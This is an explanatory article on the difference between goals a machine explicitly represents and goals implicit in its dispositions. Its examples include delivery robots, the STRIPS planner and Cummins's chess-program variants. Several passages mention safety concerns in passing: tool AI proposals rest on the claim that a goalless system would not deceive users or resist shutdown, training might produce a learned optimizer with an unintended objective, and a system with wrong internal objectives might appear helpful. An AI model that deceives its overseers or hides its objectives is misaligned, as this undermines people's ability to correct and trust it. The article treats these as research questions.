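# Explicitly represented goals and goals implicit in a system's dispositions

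## Two ways for a machine to have a goal

In artificial intelligence, philosophy and psychology, a goal is an outcome that a system directs its behaviour towards. Writers in these fields disagree about what a machine needs to have one. Some look for a part of the machine that represents the outcome and steers its choices. Others look only at whether the machine tends to bring about the outcome when conditions vary, whatever goes on inside it. The disagreement matters for AI safety because some proposals rest on the claim that a certain kind of system has no goals.

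For example, two delivery robots might carry samples to the laboratory of the same building, and both reach it from any junction of corridors. One, the map robot, stores a destination and a map. At each junction it searches the map for the shortest route to the destination and takes the first turn on that route. The other, the table robot, has a table with one instruction for each junction, such as "turn left" at junction 1 and "go straight on" at junction 2. An engineer who knew the building worked out these instructions in advance, and the table doesn't include a destination.

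On an ordinary day an observer could not tell the robots apart. Suppose, however, that a crate blocks a corridor. If the map robot's sensors detect the crate, the robot deletes that corridor from its map, searches again and goes round. The table robot gets the same turn from its table as it did yesterday, drives up to the crate and stops there. (If a passer-by carries it to a junction beyond the crate, it continues to the laboratory, since that junction has a line in the table too.)

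Suppose the laboratory moves to another room. The table robot keeps delivering to the old room. If the map robot's stored destination is "laboratory", someone only has to move that label on the map for the robot to go to the new room. If the stored destination is a room number, the map robot also goes to the old room until someone corrects the number.

Finally, someone needs a delivery to the kitchen. The map robot needs only a new stored destination. For the table robot, an engineer has to go through every line of the table, even if a few turns happen to serve both rooms. Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), makes the same comparison with an automated taxi. If the taxi runs on fixed if-then rules, its rules for turning fit a single destination, and a new destination requires a new set. A taxi that combines a goal with knowledge of its actions' effects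 needs only the new destination. It also adjusts more easily to rain, because one revised estimate of how well the brakes work changes all the driving that depends on braking, while the rule-based taxi would need many separate corrections.

The difference is greater when goals are combined. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of a rat that seeks a big cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the big cheese and a small pink one in another. Averaging the two paths might send the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. Combining the goals before planning produces a path that collects all three. Similarly, the map robot can search for a route to the laboratory through the kitchen. But combining separate tables of directions to the laboratory and the kitchen does not produce a trip to both rooms when the tables give different directions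 at a junction.

### The representational and dispositional accounts

On the **representational account**, a system has a goal only if an internal state stands for the outcome and guides what the system does. The map robot has the goal of reaching the laboratory, and the table robot has no goal. On the **dispositional account**, to have a goal is to tend to bring about an outcome across a range of conditions, whatever the mechanism. Both robots count as having the goal when only the starting point varies, but only the map robot does when corridors are blocked. Having a goal is therefore a matter of degree on this account, and it depends on which conditions one varies.

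An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, describes agents that represent a desired end state, compare it with the present state and plan how to reach it. The entry also allows for "implicit goal-directedness" in agents that represent no goal but whose learned behaviour still makes their surroundings converge on a certain state.

Both accounts resemble older positions in the philosophy of mind, where the debate has mostly been about belief. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, defines dispositionalism as the view that a person believes something when they have the relevant pattern of dispositions to behave, feel and think. Representationalism requires that the right content play the right causal role in the person's cognition. Schwitzgebel rejects it because he thinks it requires assuming too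 much about how minds are built. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the dispositionalist intuition with Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who arrives by spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to credit him with beliefs about tax deadlines before anyone knows what is in his head. A representationalist can reply that Rudolfo probably couldn't behave as he does without some internal representations. A dispositionalist may accept this and hold that the representations matter only because they produce the pattern of behaviour.

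Desire is closer to goals than belief is, and the dispositional view of desire is the more widely held one. In its simplest form, desiring an outcome is being disposed to act so as to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) records a well-known objection that, on this definition, a woman who tends to stutter would desire to stutter. Many philosophers therefore prefer a revised version, on which desiring an outcome is being disposed to take whatever actions one *believes* likely to bring it about. This excludes the stutter, but it makes desire depend on belief. The map robot has a map that plays the part of belief, while the table robot has nothing of the kind. Unless belief is itself only a set of dispositions, we can't apply the revised definition to a machine without considering its internal states.

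The dispositional account of goals can rule out the stutter in a different way, because it requires that the outcome come about under varied conditions. If something prevents the woman from stuttering, she does not look for another way to do it. Biologists and philosophers have long used two signs of this kind to identify goals. Plasticity is reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistence is compensating for disturbances. The table robot shows a good deal of plasticity but almost no persistence.

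### Representations, dispositions and policies

The strictness of the representational account depends on what counts as a representation. The least restrictive sense in *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of the concept across several sciences, covers any internal state that carries information about something, whether or not that information affects behaviour. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. The table robot also represents the laboratory, because its table carries information about where the laboratory is. Anyone who traced the turns from junction to junction would find that they all lead there. The representational account would then exclude very little, since a machine that reliably reaches an outcome will usually carry some information about it.

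A stricter sense of representation requires that the system be able to use the information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates this with a map of Toronto. A traveller who can navigate by the map can use its information about the streets, but a person who can only mop up spilled milk with it can't. The table robot reads one line at a time, and no process inside it works out the laboratory's position from the table as a whole. The map robot's search, however, uses the stored destination as a destination. From here on, "representation" means a state that stands for something and that the system uses as standing for it.

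A disposition is what a thing would do if conditions were different. A glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Defining a disposition exactly is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether a fragile thing can splinter rather than shatter, and whether the trigger can be twisting as well as striking. Goals are uncertain in the same way, since someone has to decide which obstacles a robot must overcome before the laboratory counts as its goal.

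The question "What would it do if...?" is a good guide to a system's dispositions, but it does not strictly define them. On the simple analysis, a thing has a disposition exactly when it would give the response if the stimulus occurred. In *Finkish Dispositions*, the philosopher David Lewis calls this analysis false and credits C. B. Martin with refuting it. Dispositions can come and go, and the stimulus may itself remove one. For example, a table robot might load a different table whenever a technician starts to test it. Until then it is disposed to go to the laboratory, but the test removes the disposition that the technician set out to measure.

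A **policy** π maps a system's situation *s* to an action π(*s*), or to probabilities of actions. For the table robot, π(*s*) is the turn written on the line for junction *s*. For the map robot, π(*s*) is the first turn on the shortest route from *s* to the stored destination *g*. The two policies can be identical as long as *s* ranges only over the junctions of an unobstructed building, but they differ once *s* also includes which corridors are open.

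A larger table could close that gap. In a building with 20 junctions and 30 corridors, each either open or blocked, the table would need 20 × 2³⁰ lines, or about 21 billion. A robot with this table and sensors for every corridor would go round any crate that left a way through, yet the table would still not label any place as the destination. Directed behaviour over a wide range of conditions therefore does not *logically* require a represented goal. In practice, such tables soon become impossible to build. Russell and Norvig dismiss a complete lookup table for their taxi, whose single camera delivers 50 megabytes of data every second. Flexible systems need a more compact way to produce their behaviour. Storing a goal and searching for a way to reach it is one option, but there may be others.

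### Networks that nobody wrote line by line

An engineer can open either robot and see how it works. Many current AI systems are harder to inspect because they are neural networks. A **neural network** consists of simple units, called nodes, joined by connections that each have an adjustable strength, called a weight. Numbers enter at one end and pass through the nodes, and an output emerges at the other. During **training**, an algorithm adjusts the weights, usually in a very large number of small steps, so that the outputs score better against examples or a reward signal. **Activations** are the values the nodes take while the network processes an input. They change with every input, whereas the weights normally stay fixed after training.

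Engineers who train a network to guide a robot don't write a destination into it or fill in a table for it. Training selects weights that produce successful deliveries, and the resulting network might work internally like the map robot, the table robot, or neither. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes two places researchers can look for goals, the system's behaviour and its internal states.

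Behaviour alone can mislead observers about a system's goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the concern that a system with the wrong internal objectives may appear competent and helpful because good behaviour happens to serve those objectives. Animal experiments partly avoid this problem by changing the situation. Abel and Ho describe a test in which an experimenter moves the water in a maze. If a rat with little training stops going to the old location, psychologists take this as evidence that it was guided by a goal representation and not a habit. Passing the test is more informative than failing it, because a map robot that stores a room number would also keep going to the old room, even though it has a stored destination.

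Looking inside a system is also difficult, because one has to decide what a given internal state means. Rajcic and Søgaard point to a problem of granularity that affects both methods. A mouse's goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. The same problem arises for the robots when the laboratory moves, since "go to the laboratory" and "go to the room where the laboratory used to be" fit all the earlier deliveries equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too pessimistic for the two robots, because one can move the laboratory and its label on the map and see which room each robot goes to. The problem is more serious for systems whose possible goals nobody can list in advance.

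### Tool AI and the absence of goals

**Tool AI** is a proposed kind of AI that answers, predicts or recommends and that, according to its proponents, has no goals of its own. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, the term was coined by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He agreed that a general AI built as an agent would be dangerous, but thought it unnecessary to build one that way. His example was Google Maps, which plots a route and shows it to the user instead of driving the car. Part of the case for tool AI's safety is that it would be confined to tasks such as classification and prediction, while humans would approve and carry out every action. The essayist Gwern summarises this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and then rejects it. Another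 part of the case is that a system without goals would have no reason to deceive users or resist shutdown, since these would be means to achieving a goal. The idea recurs in Eric Drexler's view, reported in the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), that a general AI need not be an agent that plans to achieve a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a similar system called "Scientist AI", which answers questions and has no persistent goals.

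### Four combinations

Saying that a machine has "no goals" could mean that nothing inside it represents an outcome, or that it does not tend to bring any outcome about. Each can be true or false regardless of the other, which gives four combinations.

| Does an internal state stand for the outcome? | Does the system tend to bring the outcome about? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The map robot, which stores its destination and finds a way round obstacles |
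| No | Yes | The table robot, which reaches the laboratory from every junction |
| Yes | No | Google Maps, which holds the user's destination but does not drive there |
| No | No | An image classifier, which labels each picture and does nothing about what happens next |

The two mixed cases need some qualification. The table robot fits its category only under a modest range of conditions, since a single crate can defeat it. The robot with 21 billion lines would be a much stronger example. Google Maps uses the destination to guide its search for a route, so a strict representationalist might say that the program has the goal of *finding* a route. It does not have the goal of getting the user to the destination, because it takes no steps to make the user arrive. The classification also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The program and a driver who follows its every instruction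 together form a larger system that represents the destination and tends to reach it.

The classifier is the easiest case for an advocate of tool AI because it has no goal on either account. Google Maps and the table robot are harder because each has a goal on only one account. If safety depends on the absence of a goal representation, Google Maps fails the requirement and the table robot passes, but if it depends on the absence of directed behaviour, the results are reversed. This raises two questions. The first is which account of goals the arguments for tool AI depend on. The second is whether a system like the table robot, but able to keep reaching its outcome under far more varied conditions, could be dangerous even though nothing inside it represents that outcome.

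## Goals written down in a program, and directives it follows without storing them

The map robot stores a destination and searches for a way to reach it. Around 1970, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built a real program on the same principle, called STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), to plan the actions of a robot that moved through rooms and pushed boxes. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes how the program takes a description of the present situation, a list of the robot's possible actions and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions that would achieve the goal.

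### A planner with a goal list

In one of Fikes and Nilsson's examples, the robot has to gather three boxes in one place. STRIPS stores the situation as a set of logical formulas, the world model:

ATR(a), AT(BOX1, b), AT(BOX2, c), AT(BOX3, d)

ATR gives the robot's position and AT gives an object's position, so the robot is at place *a* and the boxes are at *b*, *c* and *d*. The robot has two possible actions, called operators.

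| Operator | Precondition (must be true before) | Delete list (no longer true after) | Add list (true after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| goto(m, n): go from m to n | ATR(m) | ATR(m) | ATR(n) |
| push(k, m, n): push object k from m to n | AT(k, m) and ATR(m) | AT(k, m) and ATR(m) | AT(k, n) and ATR(n) |

STRIPS treats anything missing from an operator's two lists as unchanged. For example, when the robot crosses the room, the boxes stay where they are.

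The goal is a formula too:

∃x [AT(BOX1, x) ∧ AT(BOX2, x) ∧ AT(BOX3, x)]

In words, there is some place x where all three boxes are. STRIPS keeps a goal list, which at first contains only this formula. A theorem prover, a program that looks for logical proofs, tries to derive the formula from the world model. It fails because the boxes are in different places, but the unfinished proof shows what is missing. If x is *b*, box 1 is already there, and only boxes 2 and 3 still have to be at *b*.

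STRIPS now looks for an operator whose add list would supply a missing piece, and finds push(BOX2, m, b). Its precondition is that the robot and box 2 are at the same place m. STRIPS puts this precondition at the front of the goal list as a subgoal. The prover can't derive the subgoal either, since the robot is at *a* and the box is at *c*. The operator goto(m, c) would help, and its own precondition, that the robot is at some place m, is true when m is *a*. STRIPS therefore applies goto(a, c) to the world model and then push(BOX2, c, b), and takes each subgoal off the list once the model satisfies it. Only the original goal remains. The same procedure deals with box 3, and the complete plan has four steps:

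goto(a, c), push(BOX2, c, b), goto(b, d), push(BOX3, d, b)

Suppose that someone now wants boxes 1 and 2 to change places and replaces the goal with AT(BOX1, c) ∧ AT(BOX2, b). A plan for this goal has three steps:

goto(a, b), push(BOX1, b, c), push(BOX2, c, b)

The world model, the operators, the prover and the search procedure are the same as before. The plan needs no second walk, because the first push leaves the robot at *c*, next to box 2. Both plans contain the step push(BOX2, c, b), so an observer who saw only that push could not tell which goal the program had.

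Fikes and Nilsson made the same kind of change in a larger problem with four rooms, a corridor, three boxes and a light switch. They gave STRIPS three different goals and kept the initial situation and the operators the same. It produced a six-step plan to turn on the light, a four-step plan to push the boxes together and a five-step plan to reach a place in another room. The switch was too high for the robot, so the plan for the light was to push a box over to it and climb on the box, after first needlessly climbing onto the box and off again. The Institute's actual robot could neither climb boxes nor operate switches. The machine as a whole therefore represented the goal of turning on the light and could work out how to achieve it, but had no tendency to bring it about.

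The goal in STRIPS is explicit in a strong sense. While the program runs, its memory contains a formula that states the goal. Philosophers say that the program *tokens* the goal. The formula is separate from the world model, the operators and the search procedure. The planning procedure reads it to determine what is still missing, and anyone can replace it with another formula and get a plan for the new goal. A **goal slot** is a separable part of a system that holds the system's goal, so that changing the slot's content redirects the rest of the system without other changes. The goal list in STRIPS and the map robot's stored destination are both goal slots.

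A goal stored in a program is easy to read, but it may still differ from what the user meant. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a design note written before the program was finished, gives the example task "push a box to place b". The formula for this task requires only that some box be at *b*. In the three-box problem, box 1 is there from the start, so STRIPS would find the goal already satisfied and return an empty plan, although the English instruction was to push a box.

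### Location and ease of use

Suppose an engineer adds a destination field to the table robot's memory and writes "laboratory" in it, but no part of the program reads the field. The word has a definite place and anyone can replace it, but changing it to "kitchen" doesn't change where the robot goes. A location in memory is therefore not enough to give a machine a goal. It is harder to say whether a location is necessary.

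The cognitive scientist David Kirsh addressed the general problem in his 1990 article "When is information explicitly represented?". Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, reports that Kirsh began with words on a page, the most familiar example of explicit information. A word has a definite location and a definite meaning, keeps that meaning when it moves to another sentence, and can be understood directly by anyone who knows the language. Kirsh doubted that information in a mind must have all these properties to be explicit. He gave priority to access, writing that explicitness "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed". His standard was access in constant time, which in computing means that the number of steps has a fixed upper limit, however large the structure holding the information is.

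By this standard, the map robot's destination is explicit because the robot can look it up in one step. The table robot's information about the laboratory isn't explicit, because the robot has to trace the turns, which takes longer in a larger building.

STRIPS is a more difficult case because its goals are written in first-order logic, and working out the structure and meaning of such formulas is not a constant-time process, as Chandler (2000) points out in *On Being Inexplicit*. In Fikes and Nilsson's three larger tasks, theorem proving took between 73 and 85 per cent of the running time. A strict reading of Kirsh's standard could therefore exclude a goal that anyone can point to in memory. Chandler does not think this matters much, because the information is explicit once the system has extracted it and used it. Also, finding out which goal STRIPS has only requires reading the goal list,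 while finding out whether a situation satisfies that goal may require a long proof. Chess players similarly know that they want to win but often can't tell whether a position is winning.

Steiner objects to ease of use as a standard for a different reason. Much of what the human visual system processes affects what people do without ever becoming available to the rest of the mind. If explicit information must be widely accessible, this information doesn't count, even though it seems to be present in the brain in a distinct form. Steiner also objects that the standard doesn't distinguish information a system is using now from information it could easily use later. He suggests instead that a system explicitly represents something when a distinct physical structure in it has the function of carrying that content at that moment. The structure can be spread over many nerve cells and share most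 of them with other structures, as long as it is possible to tell the structures apart.

This matters for neural networks, which often use a **distributed representation**, that is, content carried by a pattern over many units, with no single place that holds it. A small example shows how this can work. Suppose a network steers a delivery robot, and the number d is +1 for the laboratory and −1 for the kitchen. Another number, c, is +1 for a full battery and −1 for a low one. The network has two units, A and B, with the following activations:

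A = d + c and B = d − c

The part of the network that steers the robot computes (A + B)/2, which equals d. The part that decides when to recharge computes (A − B)/2, which equals c. When the robot is heading to the laboratory with a full battery, A is 2 and B is 0. To send it to the kitchen instead, someone has to set A to 0 and B to −2. If they change only A to 0, both results are 0, which corresponds to no destination and no battery level.

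The network represents the destination and uses it to steer, although neither unit holds it. Steiner would deny that the representation is explicit, because the same two units carry the battery level at the same time. He reports that the philosophers Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin go further than Kirsh and drop the requirement of a distinct location altogether. On their view, the destination would be explicit if the network could use it easily and in enough different ways. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) takes a position between the two, keeping a structural requirement but treating explicitness as a matter of degree.

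A discussion of goals doesn't have to settle how to use the word "explicit". An engineer who wants to replace a goal needs to know where it is stored, but what matters to the system's behaviour is whether the system uses it. The representational account also requires use, so the two-unit network qualifies and the table robot, which never reads the word "laboratory" in its memory, does not.

### Optimizers and the human brain

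The same uncertainty affects a definition that many people in AI safety use. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues discuss the possibility that training produces a network that itself pursues an objective, perhaps one its developers did not intend. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans, policies or similar options for those that score high on an objective function, which is a rule that scores each option. To meet this definition, the system must represent that function explicitly.

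STRIPS is an optimizer in this sense if we score a plan 1 when it leads to a situation that satisfies the goal formula and 0 otherwise. The table robot is not an optimizer, even in the version with 21 billion lines, because it doesn't search or score anything.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo considers the definition a promising start, but he finds the idea of explicit representation difficult. He asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. People search through plans and compare how well they serve some purpose, so a definition of this kind should include people. Yet nobody has found a specific place in the brain that stores a person's purpose. Steiner notes that neuroscientists reject the idea of a "grandmother neuron", a single cell that represents only one particular thing.

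If explicit representation requires a separate place for the objective, the definition may exclude people, the planners we know best. If it requires only some internal state that stands for the objective, people probably qualify, but then failing to find an objective written down in a network doesn't show that the network is not an optimizer. Ngo's objection shows that "explicitly" needs a definition before anyone can apply the test to a brain or a trained network, though it doesn't affect the idea of search guided by a represented objective. Ngo's own account of goal-directed agents relies on the system representing the value of its choices, and he has said that he doesn't know how much of an improvement this is.

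Ngo also objects that the definition does not distinguish planners such as humans from local methods such as gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks. Gradient descent does not evaluate plans. This objection is about the kind of search, so it would remain even if everyone agreed on what "explicit" meant.

### The chess program that brings its queen out early

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a machine that seems to have an aim without any internal state that stands for it, unlike the machines discussed so far. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) quotes the passage in full. In it, Dennett recalls talking to the designer of a chess program, who said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early."

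The remark helped predict how the rival program would play. A queen brought out early can be attacked repeatedly, and the designer said that one could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The program had many levels of explicit representation, but according to Dennett none of them contained anything like "I should get my queen out early".

The philosopher Robert Cummins agrees with Dennett that people often describe systems in this way and that doing so is useful, but he thinks one has to ask how the description relates to what the system represents. He introduces the term **inexplicit information** for information that a system has even though no symbol or structure in it has that content. Such information may be false, as "the queen should come out early" usually is. He then considers several programs that would all fit the designer's remark and calls each of them CHESS.

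CHESS might build the goal while it runs. Suppose it has a rule to construct, in certain circumstances, the goal of deploying the highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise in the opening, when the queen is the highest-rated piece, the program will construct the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN. This goal isn't in the source code, but the program explicitly represents it while running. STRIPS does something similar when it gathers the boxes. The original goal doesn't specify a meeting place, and *b* appears only when the search constructs the step push(BOX2, m, b). Cummins finds such cases boring because the representation exists and can be found by looking in the running system. They still matter in practice because an inspector who read only the source code would miss the goal.

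In another version, the tendency lies in the order in which CHESS does things. Cummins calls this *control-implicit* information, which programmers rely on all the time. He explains it with a program that looks for faults in electrical circuits. The program checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply, so whenever it reaches the instruction to check them, it has the information that the power supply is working, even if nothing in its memory records this.

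To see how this could bring out a queen, suppose that CHESS checks its pieces in order of value, starting with the lowest, and plays the first move that scores high enough. The programmer might choose this order to keep the queen at home until it is needed. But if the programmer designed the scoring for the later parts of the game, it will give a lot of weight to aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening. Say the required score is 5. Early in the game, the best pawn move scores 2, the best knight move 3 and the best bishop move 4, while the rooks are still shut in. CHESS then checks the queen, finds a move that scores 6 and plays it. Later in the game, a knight move might score 7, and the program would never get as far as the queen. The program contains no instruction to bring the queen out early, so the programmer could not cure the habit by deleting one, though lowering the required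 score in the opening could work.

The tendency may also depend on something outside the program. Cummins calls this *domain-implicit* information. He imagines writing directions from your house to his that use only left turns, right turns and counts of intersections and houses. The directions and the layout of the streets together determine where his house is, but the directions alone don't give its location. If he also gave you directions from your house to Paul's, you could not tell whether he and Paul live in the same place unless you followed both sets or traced them on a map.

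CHESS could be like this if its programmer gave it mediocre tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Very good opponents tend to exploit these tactics with the same replies, until the program can protect its knights only by moving its queen, so the queen comes out early in game after game. Cummins says Dennett's example would then be "misleadingly described", because neither the programmer nor the machine ever thinks that the queen should come out. If anyone has that goal, it is the opponent. He adds that bringing the queen out early is still a flaw in the program, just as directions are flawed if they take you to the bus depot instead of his house.

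### A rule that the program executes

Cummins's last version contains a rule that mentions the queen:

IF IT IS EARLY IN THE GAME THEN DEPLOY THE QUEEN

Whoever wrote this rule presumably believed that the queen should come out early. Cummins denies that CHESS believes this, even though it behaves as if it did. CHESS represents the positions of the pieces and the fact that it is early in the game. It can use these representations as premises in its reasoning and, if it is able to learn, revise them in light of evidence. It can't do either with the rule, which it simply executes. Cummins compares the program to a rubber band, which behaves as if it followed the rule IF PULLED THEN STRETCH but doesn't believe or know anything about stretching.

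The program is stored as a file on the computer's disk, but Cummins argues that this file represents the rule for a different system, the interpreter that reads the instructions and carries them out. CHESS itself has no access to the file. If engineers built the same program directly into a circuit, it would play the same chess without any file.

People also often say that a system has "procedural knowledge" of the rules it executes, in the way that someone knows how to ride a bicycle. Cummins accepts the phrase only for rules that the system stores in memory and can consult. His example is a program that diagnoses faulty appliances. An expert's rule might be "if the appliance doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in". A beginner has the goal of starting the appliance, believes that it won't start if it is unplugged, and has to infer that the plug needs checking. The expert's rule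 produces the same action without reasoning about means and ends or representing the goal, much as the table robot has the turns its engineer planned but no representation of its destination.

Cummins's argument is about belief and needs some change to apply to goals, because evidence doesn't confirm a goal. The nearest equivalent would be whether the system can look for means to the goal, notice when it has achieved it and weigh it against other goals. Chess provides a simple test, because in the starting position the queen's own pawns, king and bishop keep it from moving. If a planner like STRIPS had the goal of getting the queen out, it would identify this obstacle and move a pawn to open a line. When CHESS follows its rule in the same position, it has no queen move to make, and nothing in the rule leads it to clear a path. This version of CHESS has no goal of getting its queen out on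 the representational account, and has one only to a modest degree on the dispositional account, since it brings the queen out in many positions but does little to overcome obstacles.

### Fodor's and Dennett's conclusions

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thinks that beliefs and desires are relations to internal representations, and that these representations cause behaviour. His slogan, which both Chandler and Steiner quote, is "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". He doesn't claim that every everyday remark about a belief picks out such a relation. Chandler explains that Fodor compares this to the word "water", which people once applied to all sorts of impure liquids. Chemistry later showed that the properties they cared about belong to H₂O. Similarly, Fodor treats cases with an explicit representation as the core cases. He thinks other attributions, which would include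 the remark about the queen, may be convenient but explain nothing.

Fodor can't require a system to represent everything that guides its behaviour. If it had to represent each rule before following it, it would also need a rule for applying that rule, and another for applying the second, and it would never begin. Steiner notes that Fodor therefore allows some rules to be built into the machinery. In STRIPS, for example, the goal list contains the formula about the boxes, but no formula for the directive "find a sequence of operators that makes the formulas on this list true". The search procedure does this because Fikes and Nilsson wrote it that way. Even a machine with a goal slot therefore follows at least one directive that it doesn't store as a goal.

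Dennett draws the opposite conclusion from the chess program. He thinks that a belief or desire need not be a separate internal state that takes part in causing behaviour. The designer's remark describes a feature that emerges from the program's computations, and people can use the remark to predict what the program will do. Dennett therefore doesn't count it as a defect that no component of the program corresponds to the remark. His critics might object that planets also move in accordance with Kepler's laws, yet nobody wants to say that planets believe those laws. Chandler suggests that Dennett could answer by appealing to function, since a chess program or an animal has features that serve a purpose, whereas a planet's motion serves none.

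Chandler uses the same idea to argue that CHESS has a "tacit desire" to bring its queen out. Roughly, a system tacitly desires an outcome if one of its features has the function of producing that outcome and the system contains nothing like a stored desire for it. For example, when a roundworm rubs against a certain fungus, the fungus forms a loop that strangles the worm, although no state of the fungus represents a dead worm. This account fits CHESS if a programmer deliberately wrote the rule about the queen, but not if the early queen moves are an accident, because an accidental by-product is not a function. The account also fits Dennett's story poorly, because the designer in it was complaining about a fault.

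Cummins's position seems the most useful for predicting what a machine will do. He agrees with Fodor that CHESS does not believe the rule, but he considers inexplicit information essential to explaining behaviour, since what a system represents can affect its actions only through the instructions it executes. His analysis also shows why the designer's remark, "It thinks it should get its queen out early", is a limited guide. The remark fits every version of CHESS in ordinary games against strong opponents, but the versions behave differently when conditions change. Against weak opponents, the program with the mediocre tactics may not bring its queen out early, but the program that executes the rule still will. If the programmer rates the rooks higher than the queen, the program that constructs goals at run time will try to deploy a rook. Anyone who wanted to repair the program, or predict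 how it would play in an unfamiliar tournament, would need to know which version they had.

### Four grades of internal directive

These examples suggest four grades, based on how much of the directive the system stores in a form that it can use and people can replace.

| Grade | Where the directive is | What one has to change to redirect the system | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal slot | In a separable structure that a planning procedure reads | The content of the slot | The goal list in STRIPS |
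| Distributed representation that the system uses | In a pattern over units that may also carry other information | The pattern, without disturbing the other information | The two-unit network that steers the delivery robot |
| Directive inexplicit in the flow of control | In the instructions and the order in which the system executes them | The procedure itself | CHESS when it turns to the queen because no other piece has a good enough move |
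| Tendency that depends partly on the environment | In the program and its surroundings together | The program or the surroundings | Cummins's directions to his house |

A goal that a program constructs at run time belongs in the top row, even if it exists only for a moment. The executed rule about the queen belongs with the directives in the flow of control. A programmer could find and delete that rule in seconds, but the program doesn't have such easy access to it. The table robot belongs in the bottom row, because the same table of turns would lead it to some other room in a building with a different floor plan.

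The boundary between the two lowest grades is not sharp. Cummins remarks that nearly all the information we attribute to a system lies partly in its environment. Even the version of CHESS that considers its queen last does so partly because chess openings offer few aggressive moves. One system can also have directives of several grades. STRIPS, for example, reads its goal from a list but gets its instruction to search from its code.

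A system can represent a goal without having a slot for it. The two-unit network has no slot, and an engineer who inspected A and B one at a time would not find a destination in either, yet the network represents the destination and steers by it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls goal pursuit "clean" when the goal is separable from the machinery that pursues it, and trained networks may well not be clean. Because their weights come from training, one would expect them to lack a labelled field whether or not they represent goals, so researchers have to look for distributed representations by experiment.

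The grades also don't measure how reliably a system reaches an outcome. The robot with the 21-billion-line table is in the lowest grade, because its destination depends on the building as well as the table, but in its own building it can get around blocked corridors. STRIPS is in the highest grade, but its robot could not carry out the plan it produced for turning on the light.

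## Goals as dispositions to reach an outcome despite obstacles

On the dispositional account, it doesn't matter whether or how a system stores a goal. Systems with goals must differ from systems without them in what they do, or would do, when conditions change.

This idea came partly from weapons research. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, Pickering reports in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but the work led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between the present state of affairs and a target.

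Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified behaviour only by what an object does to its surroundings and which outside events affect it, deliberately ignoring its internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition where the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event.

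They admitted that this definition was vague and relied partly on examples. People build clocks for a purpose, but a clock's hands don't move towards any final condition. A gun serves its user's purpose, but the user can also fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target, however, is purposeful in its own right.

### Negative feedback

Signals from the target guide a target-seeking torpedo while it is moving. In **negative feedback**, the difference between a system's present state and its goal controls what the system does, so as to reduce that difference. Suppose a torpedo is 8 metres to one side of its proper course. At each step it measures this error and corrects its position by *k* times the error, which multiplies the error by 1 − *k*.

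| k | Error at successive steps, in metres | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | The torpedo closes in from one side |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | It swings from side to side but still closes in |
| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | Each swing is wider than the last, and it misses |

The error shrinks whenever *k* is between 0 and 2. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine like the one in the bottom row. It chases a moving light, overshoots, turns back too sharply and eventually swings so widely that it misses. They compared it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills.

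In their classification, some purposeful behaviour has no feedback while it is under way. For example, a snake probably strikes at a frog too fast to correct the strike. Other purposeful behaviour uses prediction as well as feedback. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba just follows whatever attracts it.

### Plasticity and persistence

The philosophers Richard Braithwaite, Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel developed related theories over the following decades. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls these system-property theories, following Nagel. On these theories, whether a system is goal-directed depends on how it is organised now. Its history and its designer's intentions are not essential, so a system that came about by accident could be goal-directed. A designer could also be wrong about a system's goal, for example by unknowingly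 building a weapon whose organisation directs it at innocent people.

The theories rest on plasticity and persistence. Plasticity is reaching an outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. Tugby defines a system as persistent with respect to an outcome if and only if, when disturbances within a certain range occur, it makes compensating changes that keep it on a path to the outcome. A disturbance is anything, inside or outside the system, that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate.

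A heat-seeking missile is plastic with respect to hitting an aircraft because it can hit one from many launch points. If the aircraft turns and the missile would miss by flying straight, the turn is a disturbance, and the missile shows persistence by changing course. A breeze too weak to make the missile miss is not a disturbance, so flying through it is not evidence of persistence.

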